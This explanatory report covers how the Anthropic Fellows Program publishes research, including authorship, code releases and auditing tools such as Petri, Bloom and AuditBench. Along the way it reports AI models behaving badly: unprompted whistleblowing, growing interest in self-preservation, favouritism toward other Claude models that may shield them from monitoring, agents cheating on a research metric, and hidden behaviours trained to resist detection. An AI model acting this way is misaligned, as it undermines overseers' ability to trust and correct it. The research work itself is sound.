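# How the Anthropic Fellows Program publishes its research: papers, authorship, code and the share of fellows who publish

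## The program's terms and its goal of public research

The Anthropic Fellows Program is a research fellowship for people from outside Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Fellows work full-time on a project for about four months and receive a weekly stipend and a computing budget. A mentor, usually an Anthropic researcher, proposes and supervises the project. The program began as a small pilot in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, by Anthropic's count, and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship.

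Applicants don't need a doctorate, earlier papers or experience in machine learning. Past fellows came from physics, mathematics, cybersecurity and computer science. Over 35% of them later joined Anthropic full-time. Their public work includes Petri, a tool for auditing AI models, and a study in which one model passed a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers.

Outsiders know the program's terms from announcements, job postings and a program page, where Anthropic also states a goal for the research. For the most part, they can learn the publication rules (who approves a paper, who is listed as an author, when the code is released) only from what fellows and mentors do.

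### The announcement of December 2024

Anthropic announced the program in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. They were to start in mid-March 2025 and work 40 hours a week for six months. Their research subjects would include scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) and adversarial robustness (whether a system stays safe when someone tries to make it misbehave). Mentors would offer project ideas and meet their fellows every week. The stipend was $2,100 a week, and Anthropic set aside about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing, human data and other research costs.

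Fellows would not be Anthropic employees, but the company aimed for every fellow to have produced a "(co-)first authored research paper in AI ..." by the end of the six-month pilot. It set no penalty for missing this target and did not guarantee that it would see a paper through. Anthropic had some reason for optimism, because in the year before, its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and many, though not all, had appeared at leading venues. One was *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which the company listed as an example of the work it had in mind.

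### First authors, preprints and peer review

In machine learning, the order of names on a paper reflects what each person contributed. The first author has normally done most of the experiments and much of the writing, while the senior researcher who supervised the project often comes last. Two or more people can be co-first authors, usually marked with an asterisk and a note that they contributed equally. First authorship matters a good deal for a newcomer because employers and doctoral programs take it as evidence that the person can carry a project from idea to result, and much stronger evidence than a name in the middle of a long list.

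The prefix "co-" also means that the number of fellows who publish can differ from the number of papers they publish. Fourteen fellows who worked in pairs could all meet Anthropic's target with seven papers.

A paper can become public well before any independent expert has judged it. Researchers in the field usually post a preprint first, most often on the server arXiv, whose moderators screen submissions for subject and basic scholarly form but do not check the results. They can then submit the paper to a conference or journal for peer review, in which several researchers in the same area recommend acceptance or rejection. The main outlets in machine learning are yearly conferences, which commonly take some months to decide. A fellow who finishes a paper in the last week of a fellowship can therefore post a preprint and submit the paper before the fellowship ends, but is unlikely to have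 it accepted by then. Anthropic did not name a venue or mention review in its 2024 target, so on an ordinary reading a preprint would have met it.

Some research never becomes a paper. Anthropic announced the program on its *Alignment Science Blog*, which is meant for early results and short notes that the company's alignment team considers too slight for a formal paper, though it also includes summaries of full papers. Authors may also release a repository, a public folder of code, usually on the website GitHub, that others can copy and run. Readers can use it to check whether the experiment produces the numbers in the paper. Otherwise they have to rebuild the experiment from a written description, which can fail if the description leaves out even small details.

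### The rule on public models and tools

The 2024 terms also required all projects to use publicly available APIs and open-source models. An API (application programming interface) lets a programmer send requests to a model running on a company's computers and receive its answers, without getting a copy of the model. Models called open-source are often, more strictly, open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds), though the developer may keep the training data and training code private. Anthropic sells access to Claude through an API, so fellows could study Claude with the same access as a paying customer, but they could not use unreleased models or the company's internal software.

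Anthropic gave no reason for the rule. It probably makes publication easier, though this is an inference. A paper about an unreleased model could disclose what the model can do, how the company trained it or when a product might come out, so someone at the company would have to check the draft for such details. Code that depends on internal libraries is useless to outsiders until someone rewrites it. A project that uses only public models raises few such problems, and another group with enough money can repeat the experiment on the same models.

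Even under this rule, an experiment can become impossible to repeat exactly, because a company can alter or withdraw a model that it offers through an API. Downloaded weights do not change, so they are the safer basis for results that others may check years later. A fellowship still involves some confidential information, because fellows talk every week with staff who know about unpublished work.

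The rule may simply be a security measure, since fellows are not employees and companies commonly restrict outsiders' access to internal systems. In that case, easier publication was a by-product.

### Shorter fellowships and a looser goal

Anthropic revised the terms twice within about a year. It first changed them in a mid-2025 posting for a cohort (a group of fellows who start at about the same time) due to begin that October, then again in its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts.

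| | Announcement of December 2024 | Posting with August 2025 deadline | Posting with January 2026 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six months | About two months, with a possible extension of four | Four months, with a possible extension |
| Weekly stipend in the US | $2,100 | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Models and tools | Public APIs and open-source models for all projects | "External infrastructure" | "Primarily" external infrastructure |
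| Goal | A (co-)first-authored paper from every fellow | A public output, for example a paper submission | A public output, for example a paper submission |

The first two months of the 2025 format were in effect a trial period. Whether a fellow got a further four months depended on how well the collaboration was going, and Anthropic asked for people who could stay at least two months and "ideally 6 months". Two months is very little time for someone new to a field to run a set of experiments and write them up, so a fellow without an extension had a poor chance of finishing a paper. Every fellow now gets four months, which is twice the old minimum but a third less than the pilot offered. Research funding grew at the same time, to about $15,000 a month for computing, plus other expenses.

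Anthropic also changed the goal in 2025, dropping the first-author target from its recruitment text before it could know how the pilot cohort would finish. Applications for the October cohort closed on 17 August 2025, when the pilot fellows still had about a month left on the announced timetable.

The 2025 wording is looser. A "public output" may be a blog post, a dataset or a piece of software, and a paper "submission" need not be accepted. The goal also now applies to the project rather than the fellow, and doesn't mention the fellow's place in the author list. A fellow who ends up as fourth author on a large joint paper would miss the 2024 goal, but the project would fully meet the 2025 goal. The fellowship may be equally good under either wording.

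In mid-2025, Anthropic wrote that fellows "will use external infrastructure." A few months later, the 2026 call changed this to "will primarily use," without explaining why. On its face, the new wording permits a project to rely in part on Anthropic's own models or tools. The advantages of the original rule are weaker for such a project, because there is again internal material to check before release, and outsiders may be unable to run parts of the work.

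Fellows are still not legally employed by Anthropic. Under the 2025 posting, a "third-party talent partner" was their employer of record, meaning it formally employed them and handled their pay and benefits while they worked with Anthropic. Constellation, which runs the shared workspace in Berkeley, California, manages applications and interviews for the 2026 cohorts.

### The workstreams of 2026

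Until 2026 the program's subject was AI safety, which included security. For the May and July cohorts, Anthropic advertised a separate AI security track under the same terms, including the sentence on external infrastructure and public output. The postings for the cohort of 20 July 2026 already divided the program into what Anthropic calls workstreams. In June, Rumage (2026) counted five in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and a track for economics, society and policy. USC Viterbi (2026) sent engineering students the same list in September, with the last track called the Anthropic Institute.

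The description of the program broadened as its research subjects did. In the call that closed in January 2026, the program's purpose was to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". In a later version, posted for graduate students on UChicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, the purpose is to "foster AI research and engineering talent", with no mention of safety in that sentence. The goal of a public output is worded identically in both versions, and Rumage also describes it as the task of fellows in general.

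A single goal suits some of these subjects better than others. Anthropic reports that fellows built AI agents that found two "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws the software's makers did not yet know about. Researchers who find such flaws normally tell the makers first and withhold the details until there is a fix, so a security paper may come out late or with parts missing. Economists often list authors alphabetically, so a first-author target would have meant little to them. The looser wording suits both fields better than the original would have, whatever Anthropic's reason for adopting it.

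It is less clear that the two engineering workstreams will lead to public research. Work on machine learning systems makes models faster or cheaper to train and run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts tasks in an "environment", a program that sets each task and scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Both kinds of work can serve safety, but they are also standard ways to improve a model's capabilities. A good training environment for Claude is commercially valuable to Anthropic and would also be useful to its competitors. If a fellow spends four months building one, the company has an obvious reason to keep it private, and the project may leave nothing to publish. This is again an inference from the kind of work, and Anthropic has not said that it exempts any workstream from the goal of a public output.

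### The Conceptual Reasoning fellowship

In October 2026 Anthropic advertised a fellowship on quite different terms. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting invites specialists in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law to work alongside its research teams from 12 January to 8 May 2027. Crawford (2026) shared the call with law professors in *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic*. The earlier postings required fluent Python programming, which would have excluded most of them. Candidates need a doctorate, finished or nearly so, or equivalent research experience. The fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months. Rumage calculates that the ordinary stipend comes to a little more than $65,000 over the same period.

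These fellows get "frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tooling", which the 2024 rule withheld. Their task is to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities" in their own discipline, and their listed duties include designing evaluations and reinforcement learning environments. A philosopher might write hard ethics cases that call for a normative judgment, and an economist might write modelling problems with known answers. Improving the model is part of their job description, whereas in the reinforcement learning workstream it is only a likely use of the work.

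The posting neither promises nor forbids publication. Its description of the program doesn't mention papers or public outputs, and the closest it comes to a goal is a request for people comfortable with "delivering concrete results". Some of the sample projects, such as a set of legal data relevant to AI policy, could make respectable academic papers. But a test becomes much less useful once its questions and answers are public, because later models may learn them in training, and a project that relies on internal tools is harder for outsiders to repeat. An academic who needs a publication from those four months would do well to agree on this with Anthropic before accepting.

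The fellowship shares its name and its employer-of-record arrangement with the older program, and the posting refers to "the Fellows program" in its section on work permits. The fellowship is not among the five workstreams on USC Viterbi's September list. When Anthropic next reports the share of fellows who publish, the meaning of that number will depend on whether it includes this fellowship's participants.

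Anthropic has since adapted the model again, for professors, technical founders and senior engineers. It opened a round of its Residency, with placements of six weeks to six months and applications due by 22 November 2026. The Residency aims for every resident to finish able to go on working full-time in AI research, at Anthropic or elsewhere, whereas the 2024 pilot aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper.

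## Where fellows' papers appear and who signs them, 2025 to 2026

Fellows usually post their papers as preprints on arXiv, often with a summary on one of Anthropic's blogs. Some papers later pass peer review at a conference. No single list covers everything a cohort produced, so readers have to search several sites to find it all.

### Preprints, blogs and conferences

Anthropic refers readers of its program page to the *Alignment Science Blog* for "a full list of fellows' projects". The blog's monthly index lists finished papers, software tools and calls for applications, along with the short notes that the team started the blog to publish.

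Two of the finished papers come from overlapping teams of fellows. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can do worse on some tasks when they reason for longer. Half a year later, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error is random and how much is consistent. Both full papers are on arXiv, and the blog entries announce them.

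The index, however, omits several projects that Anthropic credits to fellows. Its entries give a title and a sentence or two of description, but no authors or any mark for fellows' work, so a reader has to open each post to find out. In one of the missing projects, fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Anthropic published that study on the blog of its Frontier Red Team, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. On its main research pages, it published a method of tracing the steps a model takes toward an answer and the 2025 experiments in which models in simulated companies resorted to blackmail. In a job posting from early 2026, Anthropic told applicants to look for past projects on both the alignment and the red-team blogs.

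Authors and colleagues also copy posts to LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with alignment researchers. The person who copied the announcement of Petri, the auditing tool, for example, had not worked on it and could not promise that the authors would answer questions.

Conferences are the slowest route to publication. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its internal activity that a researcher can read even while the model processes unrelated text. They posted early results on LessWrong, then wrote a paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which went on to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues.

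### TASTE, from fellows' proposals to a forum discussion

One project from the summer of 2026 was released without a conference or journal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell a strong safety research proposal from a weaker one. Companies that hope to automate safety research need to know this, because no automatic test can determine whether an idea about the risks of future systems is worth pursuing. The best available standard is the preference of experienced researchers, who often disagree.

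Baig and colleagues collected 93 proposals that people had presented to the Fellows Program's late 2025 and early 2026 cohorts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have prompted them. They removed the poor questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45. The model then generated 135 new proposals from these questions.

Ten safety researchers from Constellation and MATS, another research fellowship, then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

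The final benchmark includes only the clearest cases. A researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals in a pair and score them at least two points apart. The team also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs.

Baig and colleagues estimated how well a person would do on the pairs of proposals by comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion. The two agreed 77% of the time, but this figure is rough because it often combines one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both.

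The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. The other models' scores were consistent with guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the one that stuck more closely to it, despite being warned against this.

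The blog post appeared on 28 August 2026 with a link to the full paper, a PDF on Anthropic's own server. A company can publish a paper this way without waiting for arXiv's moderators or a conference's reviewers, but the process includes no outside check.

A copy of the post on LessWrong drew some criticism. One reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. In a reply, the team agreed that it would be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. A third worried that Anthropic could use the benchmark to improve its models' research judgment in general, not just in safety. A peer reviewer might well have raised the first two points before publication. The conclusion on Anthropic's blog is still that models trail "expert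 human researchers", and it doesn't mention the researchers' discussion.

### The usual byline

Baig, the fellow on the TASTE team, comes first in the author list, with the affiliation "Anthropic Fellows Program". Hailey Joren and Joe Benton follow, with the affiliation "Anthropic". According to the blog, the work "was done as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program".

Other papers have similar bylines. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) presents a way to compare the internals of models with different designs. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, autumn 2026) uses a model's internal activity to guide an automated search for conversations in which the model misbehaves. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studies whether AI models show consideration for one another.

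| Paper | Date | Fellows | Others | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues | July 2025 | First six authors | Five, from universities, companies and Constellation | Last three |
| Hägele and colleagues | January 2026 | First two | One, from Constellation | Last two |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | February 2026 | First | None | Second |
| Baig and colleagues | August 2026 | First | None | Last two |
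| Jao and Lampinen | October 2026 | First | None | Second |
| Cassel and colleagues | November 2026 | First two, who also list Anthropic | None | Third |

In all six papers, a fellow is listed first and an Anthropic researcher last. Anthropic's early 2026 posting listed four of the last authors (Ethan Perez, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Trenton Bricken and Joe Benton) as potential mentors, so the order follows the field's custom of putting the supervisor last. Several fellows also list a university, and some give a private or academic email address, which fits their status as outsiders.

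The 2025 paper lists six fellows in a row, a large number for a program whose pilot was meant for 10 to 15 people. All six published, but judging by name order alone, only Gema met Anthropic's first-author goal at the time.

Cassel and Azarbal are a partial exception, because they list both the program and Anthropic, and Cassel gives an Anthropic email address. They most likely joined the staff after their fellowship, as many fellows do, and before the paper came out. A reader who sees only the Anthropic affiliation could mistake the paper for ordinary company research.

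The ICLR paper on narrow finetuning departs further from the pattern. Its affiliations include the Anthropic Fellows Program, MATS and the Swiss university EPFL, but none of its seven authors appears to be on Anthropic's staff. The last author is Neel Nanda, a long-standing MATS mentor. The usual order holds in six of these seven papers, one of them with the double affiliation. The true proportion may be lower, because a search for papers that name the program would miss fellows who listed only a university.

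### Papers that two programs claim

MATS runs 12-week research cohorts in Berkeley, with an optional extension of six to twelve months in London. It names three of the ICLR paper's seven authors as MATS fellows on its website: Clément Dumas, Julian Minder and Helena Casademunt. The website also lists Petri, which Anthropic counts among the published work of its own fellows.

Petri (Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues) has eight authors. MATS names only one of them, Isha Gupta, as its fellow in its entry for the paper. As is usual on fellows' papers, the last two authors, Sara Price and Samuel Bowman, are on Anthropic's list of mentors.

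Both programs can be right to claim Petri. Its team may have included people from each, or one person may have gone through both, perhaps finishing in the second a project that began in the first. The public entries don't show which happened. Neither program mentions the other when it claims credit, and each seems to count any paper signed by at least one of its own people, so adding up the two lists would count Petri twice. Universities can claim some of the same papers too, since the fellows Gema and Hägele also belong to Edinburgh and EPFL, respectively.

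Anthropic may also have credited a fellow with work that predates the program. On the program page, it credits "an Anthropic fellow" with a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety measures) after seeing only a few examples. This description closely matches *Rapid Response*, which has a November 2024 entry on the *Alignment Science Blog*, a month before Anthropic announced the program. If it is the same work, the "fellow" was probably one of the outside collaborators whose projects led Anthropic to set up the program.

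### Authorship rules and company review

Anthropic has not published a rule explaining these bylines. The closest it came was the first-author goal in its 2024 announcement. Neither that announcement nor the later recruitment pages cover who decides the order of names, who owns the results and code, or whether anyone at the company must approve a draft. Fellows presumably sign an agreement on ownership and confidentiality, but its terms are not public. No fellow appears to have publicly described how a paper got approved.

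Some review almost certainly takes place, because at least one Anthropic researcher signed each of the six papers in the table, and co-authors normally read a draft and can object to it. It is unknown whether lawyers, security staff or managers also read drafts. The ICLR paper suggests that a fellow can publish without an Anthropic co-author, though it may be a special case because so many of its authors came through MATS.

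Anthropic influences the research long before there is a draft. Mentors "pitch" their ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with the mentor. The projects also have to fit Anthropic's research priorities. A fellow who wanted to investigate whether Anthropic keeps its own safety commitments might have trouble finding a mentor. None of the seven papers is about the company's conduct, although a program in experimental machine learning would probably produce few papers on that subject anyway.

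A paper by Gema and colleagues gives better evidence on whether the company holds back bad news about Claude. The researchers asked models trivial questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and surrounded them with irrelevant mathematics or computer code. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly when it reasoned little or not at all. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematics and to about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the mathematics when the researchers set how long it should reason. In separate tests, longer reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 express more interest in its own preservation. Three Anthropic employees signed the paper, and the company announced it on its blog.

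Sixteen months later, Cassel and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 treated other Claude models with more consideration than it treated models from other companies. When it dealt with another Claude, it acknowledged this bias in 10% of cases, denied it in 3%, and mostly didn't mention who the other model was. Opus 4.8 also showed the most consideration overall. Cassel and colleagues warn that a model that cares about other models may have a motive to shield them from monitoring or shutdown, and AI developers often rely on one model to check another.

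These papers make a simple ban on unflattering results very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about harder cases. Both study models already on sale, so any customer with enough time and money could have found the same faults, and both also report problems in competitors' models. DeepSeek R1, for example, fell from 70% to 30% on one version of the counting test, a much steeper drop than Claude's. A paper about a serious flaw that only Claude had, or one in an unreleased model, would better test what the company allows. Published papers also can't show how many drafts the company stopped or changed.

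The program relies on public models. When fellows use only these to study a model's internal activity, any faults they find will be in other companies' models, whether or not anyone at Anthropic wants that. Such research requires a model's weights, and Anthropic does not release Claude's. Jao and Lampinen therefore searched for misbehavior in Google's open-weight Gemma models and used Claude only to conduct and score the audits. Jiralerspong and Bricken found internal features linked to Chinese Communist Party alignment in Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model built on it, and to American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama.

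## What is released with the papers: code, models and data

Fellows have released different combinations of code, data and trained models with their papers. Anthropic doesn't say on the program page what fellows should release with a paper, so applicants have to judge from past projects. The best documented of these is Petri, an auditing tool.

### How Petri works

Developers want to know how a new model will behave in situations that are hard to stage, such as handling a company's email while its managers hide a crime. To build such a test by hand, a researcher has to write the fictional emails, set up software tools for the model to use, run the model and read the transcripts. With Petri, other AI models do most of this work.

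The researcher starts with a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of what to test. An "auditor" model plans the test and holds a conversation with the "target", the model under examination. The auditor plays the user, writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and makes up a result whenever the target uses a tool, so the target may treat invented text as real company files. If one approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A third model, the "judge", scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the researcher can read the most worrying conversations first.

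Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with a trial of 14 leading models on 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall on misaligned behavior, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional". Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison, and 111 scenarios are too few to cover many unusual cases.

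The transcripts were probably more informative than the ranking. When models found wrongdoing in a fictional organization's documents, some tried to report it to outsiders without being told to. A few did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following familiar story patterns more than a consistent wish to prevent harm. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest for whistleblowing in the original scenario, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

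### Version 2.0 and the move to Meridian Labs

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, a post from 22 January 2026, describes two changes to address this. A classifier now checks what the auditor is about to send and triggers a rewrite if it looks implausible. The team also rewrote the old seed instructions in more concrete detail so that the auditor had less to invent. Together, the changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. However, some models now missed opportunities to misbehave because the auditor had surrounded those opportunities with ordinary material.

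Version 2.0 also added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. In the new trial, two auditors ran every seed on each model, and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. This gave 1,086 scores per model and made the ranking less dependent on one company's judge. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. The post credits both MATS and the Fellows Program with Petri's development, which explains why both programs list it as their own.

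The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began using Petri before its release and built some of its tests of Sonnet 4.5 with an early version. According to Anthropic, the institute later made Petri a major part of how it checks whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed control of Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 8 May 2026). Anthropic wanted Petri to be independent of any AI company so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. Claude models had come first or tied for first in both published comparisons, and Anthropic had used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Competitors would have had little reason to trust a ranking from a tool whose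 scoring rules Anthropic could change.

The handover leaves some sources of bias in place. Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, *Inspect Petri*, describes the project as a collaboration with the UK institute's red team, but its example commands still use one Claude model as the auditor and another as the judge. Users can choose other models, but many will probably copy the examples.

Anyone can install Petri and run the full set of seeds. A full run takes a few hours and requires what Meridian Labs calls "a non-trivial API spend", because each test can last up to 30 turns and a leading model has to judge the result. Petri's tests can also involve harmful content, and Meridian Labs warns that companies may block the accounts of customers who send too many harmful requests.

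### Bloom and AuditBench

Petri is best suited to finding behavior that nobody expected. To measure how often a known behavior occurs, researchers can use *Bloom*, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released two months after Petri. The user describes one behavior, and models invent many scenarios around it, act them out with the target model and score the results from 1 to 10. As examples, Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviors, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions, in 16 models.

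Bloom is very likely fellows' work too, although Anthropic announced it without mentioning the program and MATS lists it as the work of its own fellow Isha Gupta. A later paper, AuditBench, gives the Anthropic Fellows Program as the affiliation of Bloom's first three authors, Gupta, Kai Fronsdal and Abhay Sheshadri. Gupta evidently took part in both programs.

Bloom's repository contains the settings for the published experiments, with example transcripts. Rerunning an experiment produces different conversations because the models write new scenarios each time, but Gupta and colleagues found that overall results usually changed little between runs. They ask users to cite the settings file with every score. The file for one experiment, which reused scenarios from an earlier run, is only representative.

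The choice of judge is a bigger obstacle. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the published benchmarks, and its scores on 40 transcripts had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, compared with only 0.47 for GPT-5. If Anthropic withdraws Opus 4.1, outsiders will have to use a different judge and may get different results even with the original settings.

An outsider can repeat more of the work in *AuditBench* (2026), for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviors, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. Each model has one of 14 behaviors and doesn't admit to it when asked directly. Five of the first six authors list the Fellows Program as an affiliation.

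With AuditBench, the researchers know what behavior they hid in each model, so they can count how often an audit finds it. When Petri finds nothing wrong with a commercial model, the model may be harmless or the audit may have missed something. The researchers' most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target model. Hidden behaviors were easier to detect when models had learned them from synthetic documents rather than demonstrations, and training models more strongly not to confess made detection harder.

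Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the auditing agent and the evaluation framework, so other groups can test new auditing methods on the same 56 models.

### Circuit tracing and automated research

Fellows also released a tool that shows part of how a model arrives at an answer. It produces an attribution graph, which maps internal features that contributed to an output and how they influenced each other. According to Anthropic, users can test the graph by changing a feature's value and seeing whether the output changes. The tool works only on supported models, and outsiders can't use it on Claude because Claude's weights are private.

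Model spec midtraining, another fellows' project, came out in May 2026. A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. According to Anthropic, teaching models the content of their spec before alignment training improves how well that training carries over to new situations. The trained models would be especially useful to anyone checking that claim, who could test them on new situations without paying to train their own.

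Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the most ambitious of these projects, in which fellows automated research on weak-to-strong supervision. In this setup, a strong model learns from a weaker one. It is a proxy for scalable oversight, with the weak model standing in for human supervisors. Results are scored from 0, where the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 1, where it does as well as it can.

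Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. Some copies cheated, including one that ignored the teacher on math problems and had the strong model choose the most common answer, because that answer was usually right. The researchers disqualified these entries. The best legitimate method scored 0.94 on new math tasks but only 0.47 on coding.

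The code and datasets are public, and both models in the main experiment are small open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba. The agents' work cost about $18,000, a little more than one fellow's monthly computing budget, so a well-funded university group could repeat it while Opus 4.6 remains available. Outsiders can't repeat the final test, in which Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Readers therefore have to rely on Anthropic's report for the most direct evidence of whether the method is useful for large commercial models.

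Anthropic writes in a footnote to the study that it uses "open-weights models for all Anthropic Fellows projects". This can't be literally true, because Petri's trials included commercial models and the automated researchers were copies of Claude. The company may mean only the models that fellows train.

| Project | Evidence that it is fellows' work | Released | Main obstacle to repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
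| Petri | Anthropic credits the program, along with MATS | Code and seed instructions | Companies can change or withdraw the commercial models |
| Bloom | Its first three authors appear as fellows on a later paper | Code, settings and example transcripts | New scenarios on each run, and dependence on one judge |
| AuditBench | Five of the first six authors list the program | Models, auditing agent and evaluation framework | Computing costs |
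| Circuit tracing | Anthropic credits fellows | Code | Works only on supported models |
| Automated researchers | Anthropic calls it a fellows' study | Code and datasets | The test on Claude Sonnet 4 used internal systems |

Anthropic calls Petri, Bloom and the circuit-tracing tool open-source, which normally means that a license lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. It describes the automated researchers' code and datasets only as "publicly available". That doesn't necessarily include permission to build on them, so anyone who plans to should check the license first.

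### Upkeep after a fellowship

Petri and Bloom both started out on GitHub under "safety-research", an organization account that several people can manage. When a fellow leaves, the remaining managers can still accept corrections and give newcomers access, though someone has to take on that work. If the code is in a fellow's personal account, only the fellow can do this, and a former fellow with a new job may not have time. Others can copy the repository and fix the copy if the license allows it, but the link in the paper will still lead to the old version.

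Petri soon needed that work. The first version let the auditor write the opening words of the target's reply, a technique called prefilling. Many leading models no longer allow this, so Meridian Labs now leaves it off by default. Version 3.0 separated the auditor from the target so users could adapt each one, and some programs written for version 2.0 no longer work with it. Meridian Labs keeps the older version available for download, which helps anyone repeating a study that used it.

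Meridian Labs has also rebuilt Bloom to run on Petri's framework. This version, *Petri Bloom*, comes with 20 ready-made behaviors. Other developers have built on Petri too. One project, which appeared on LessWrong as *a multi agent extension for petri*, extends it to tests with several agents. Few research projects can expect this much attention, and Petri had the advantage of users at Anthropic and in the British government.

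Fellows can lose some visibility when another organization takes over a project. In its introduction to Petri, Meridian Labs credits the original work to Anthropic's alignment team and doesn't mention the fellowship. Its recommended citation still names Fronsdal, Gupta and the other original authors, so they keep the academic credit.

### Smart contracts and other dual-use work

Research is dual-use when the same result can help both defenders and attackers. The clearest example among the fellows' work is the smart-contract project of late 2025, which found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in simulation. Anthropic concluded that profitable attacks by autonomous agents are "now technically feasible." An agent that developers could use to find mistakes in a contract before launch could also help a thief find contracts to steal from.

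The usual practice of withholding details until a vulnerability is fixed works less well for smart contracts, because developers often can't change a contract once it is on a blockchain. On the program page, Anthropic gives the total value of the vulnerabilities but doesn't identify the contracts or explain the attacks. Even the total may help criminals somewhat, since it suggests that building such an agent would be profitable, but it also gives developers a reason to check their contracts sooner.

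Much of the risk depends on which part of a project becomes public. Examples of past attacks in which victims lost money add little to what criminals know, but a working agent that finds new targets could save them months of effort. A team can therefore publish its results and some test cases while keeping the agent private, though this makes it harder for other researchers to check how well the agent performs.

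Some of the fellows' safety research poses a similar problem. SLEIGHT-Bench is a collection of transcripts that Anthropic says exploit the blind spots of leading AI monitoring systems. Developers need such examples to improve their monitors, but someone trying to get past a monitor could study the same transcripts. AuditBench's models are probably less sensitive than its training methods, which show how to make a hidden behavior harder to detect.

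## The share of fellows who publish: from "over 80%" to "over 65%"

In December 2025 Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows had written papers. On the program page, it now gives a figure of over 65%. The first figure covers one small cohort, while the second covers all fellows since early 2025. Anthropic also changed its wording for what a fellow must have done to be counted, so the real drop may be larger or smaller than 15 points.

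### How the wording changed

Anthropic wrote in its original call for applications, in December 2025, that over 80% of the first cohort "produced papers". It posted the result on X on 11 December, and has since rewritten the call. *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship* (2025), on the mostly cryptocurrency site Blockchain.News, repeats the result, saying that 80% "published their work as a paper" and 40% had joined Anthropic full-time.

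| Date | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Original call for applications | Over 80% of the first cohort "produced papers" |
| 11 December 2025 | Post on X, according to Blockchain.News | 80% of the first cohort "published their work as a paper" |
| January to March 2026 | Job postings | "In our previous cohorts, over 80% of fellows produced papers" |
| From April 2026 | Job postings | "In one of our earlier cohorts, over 80% of fellows produced papers" |
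| Autumn 2026 | Program page | "Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship" |

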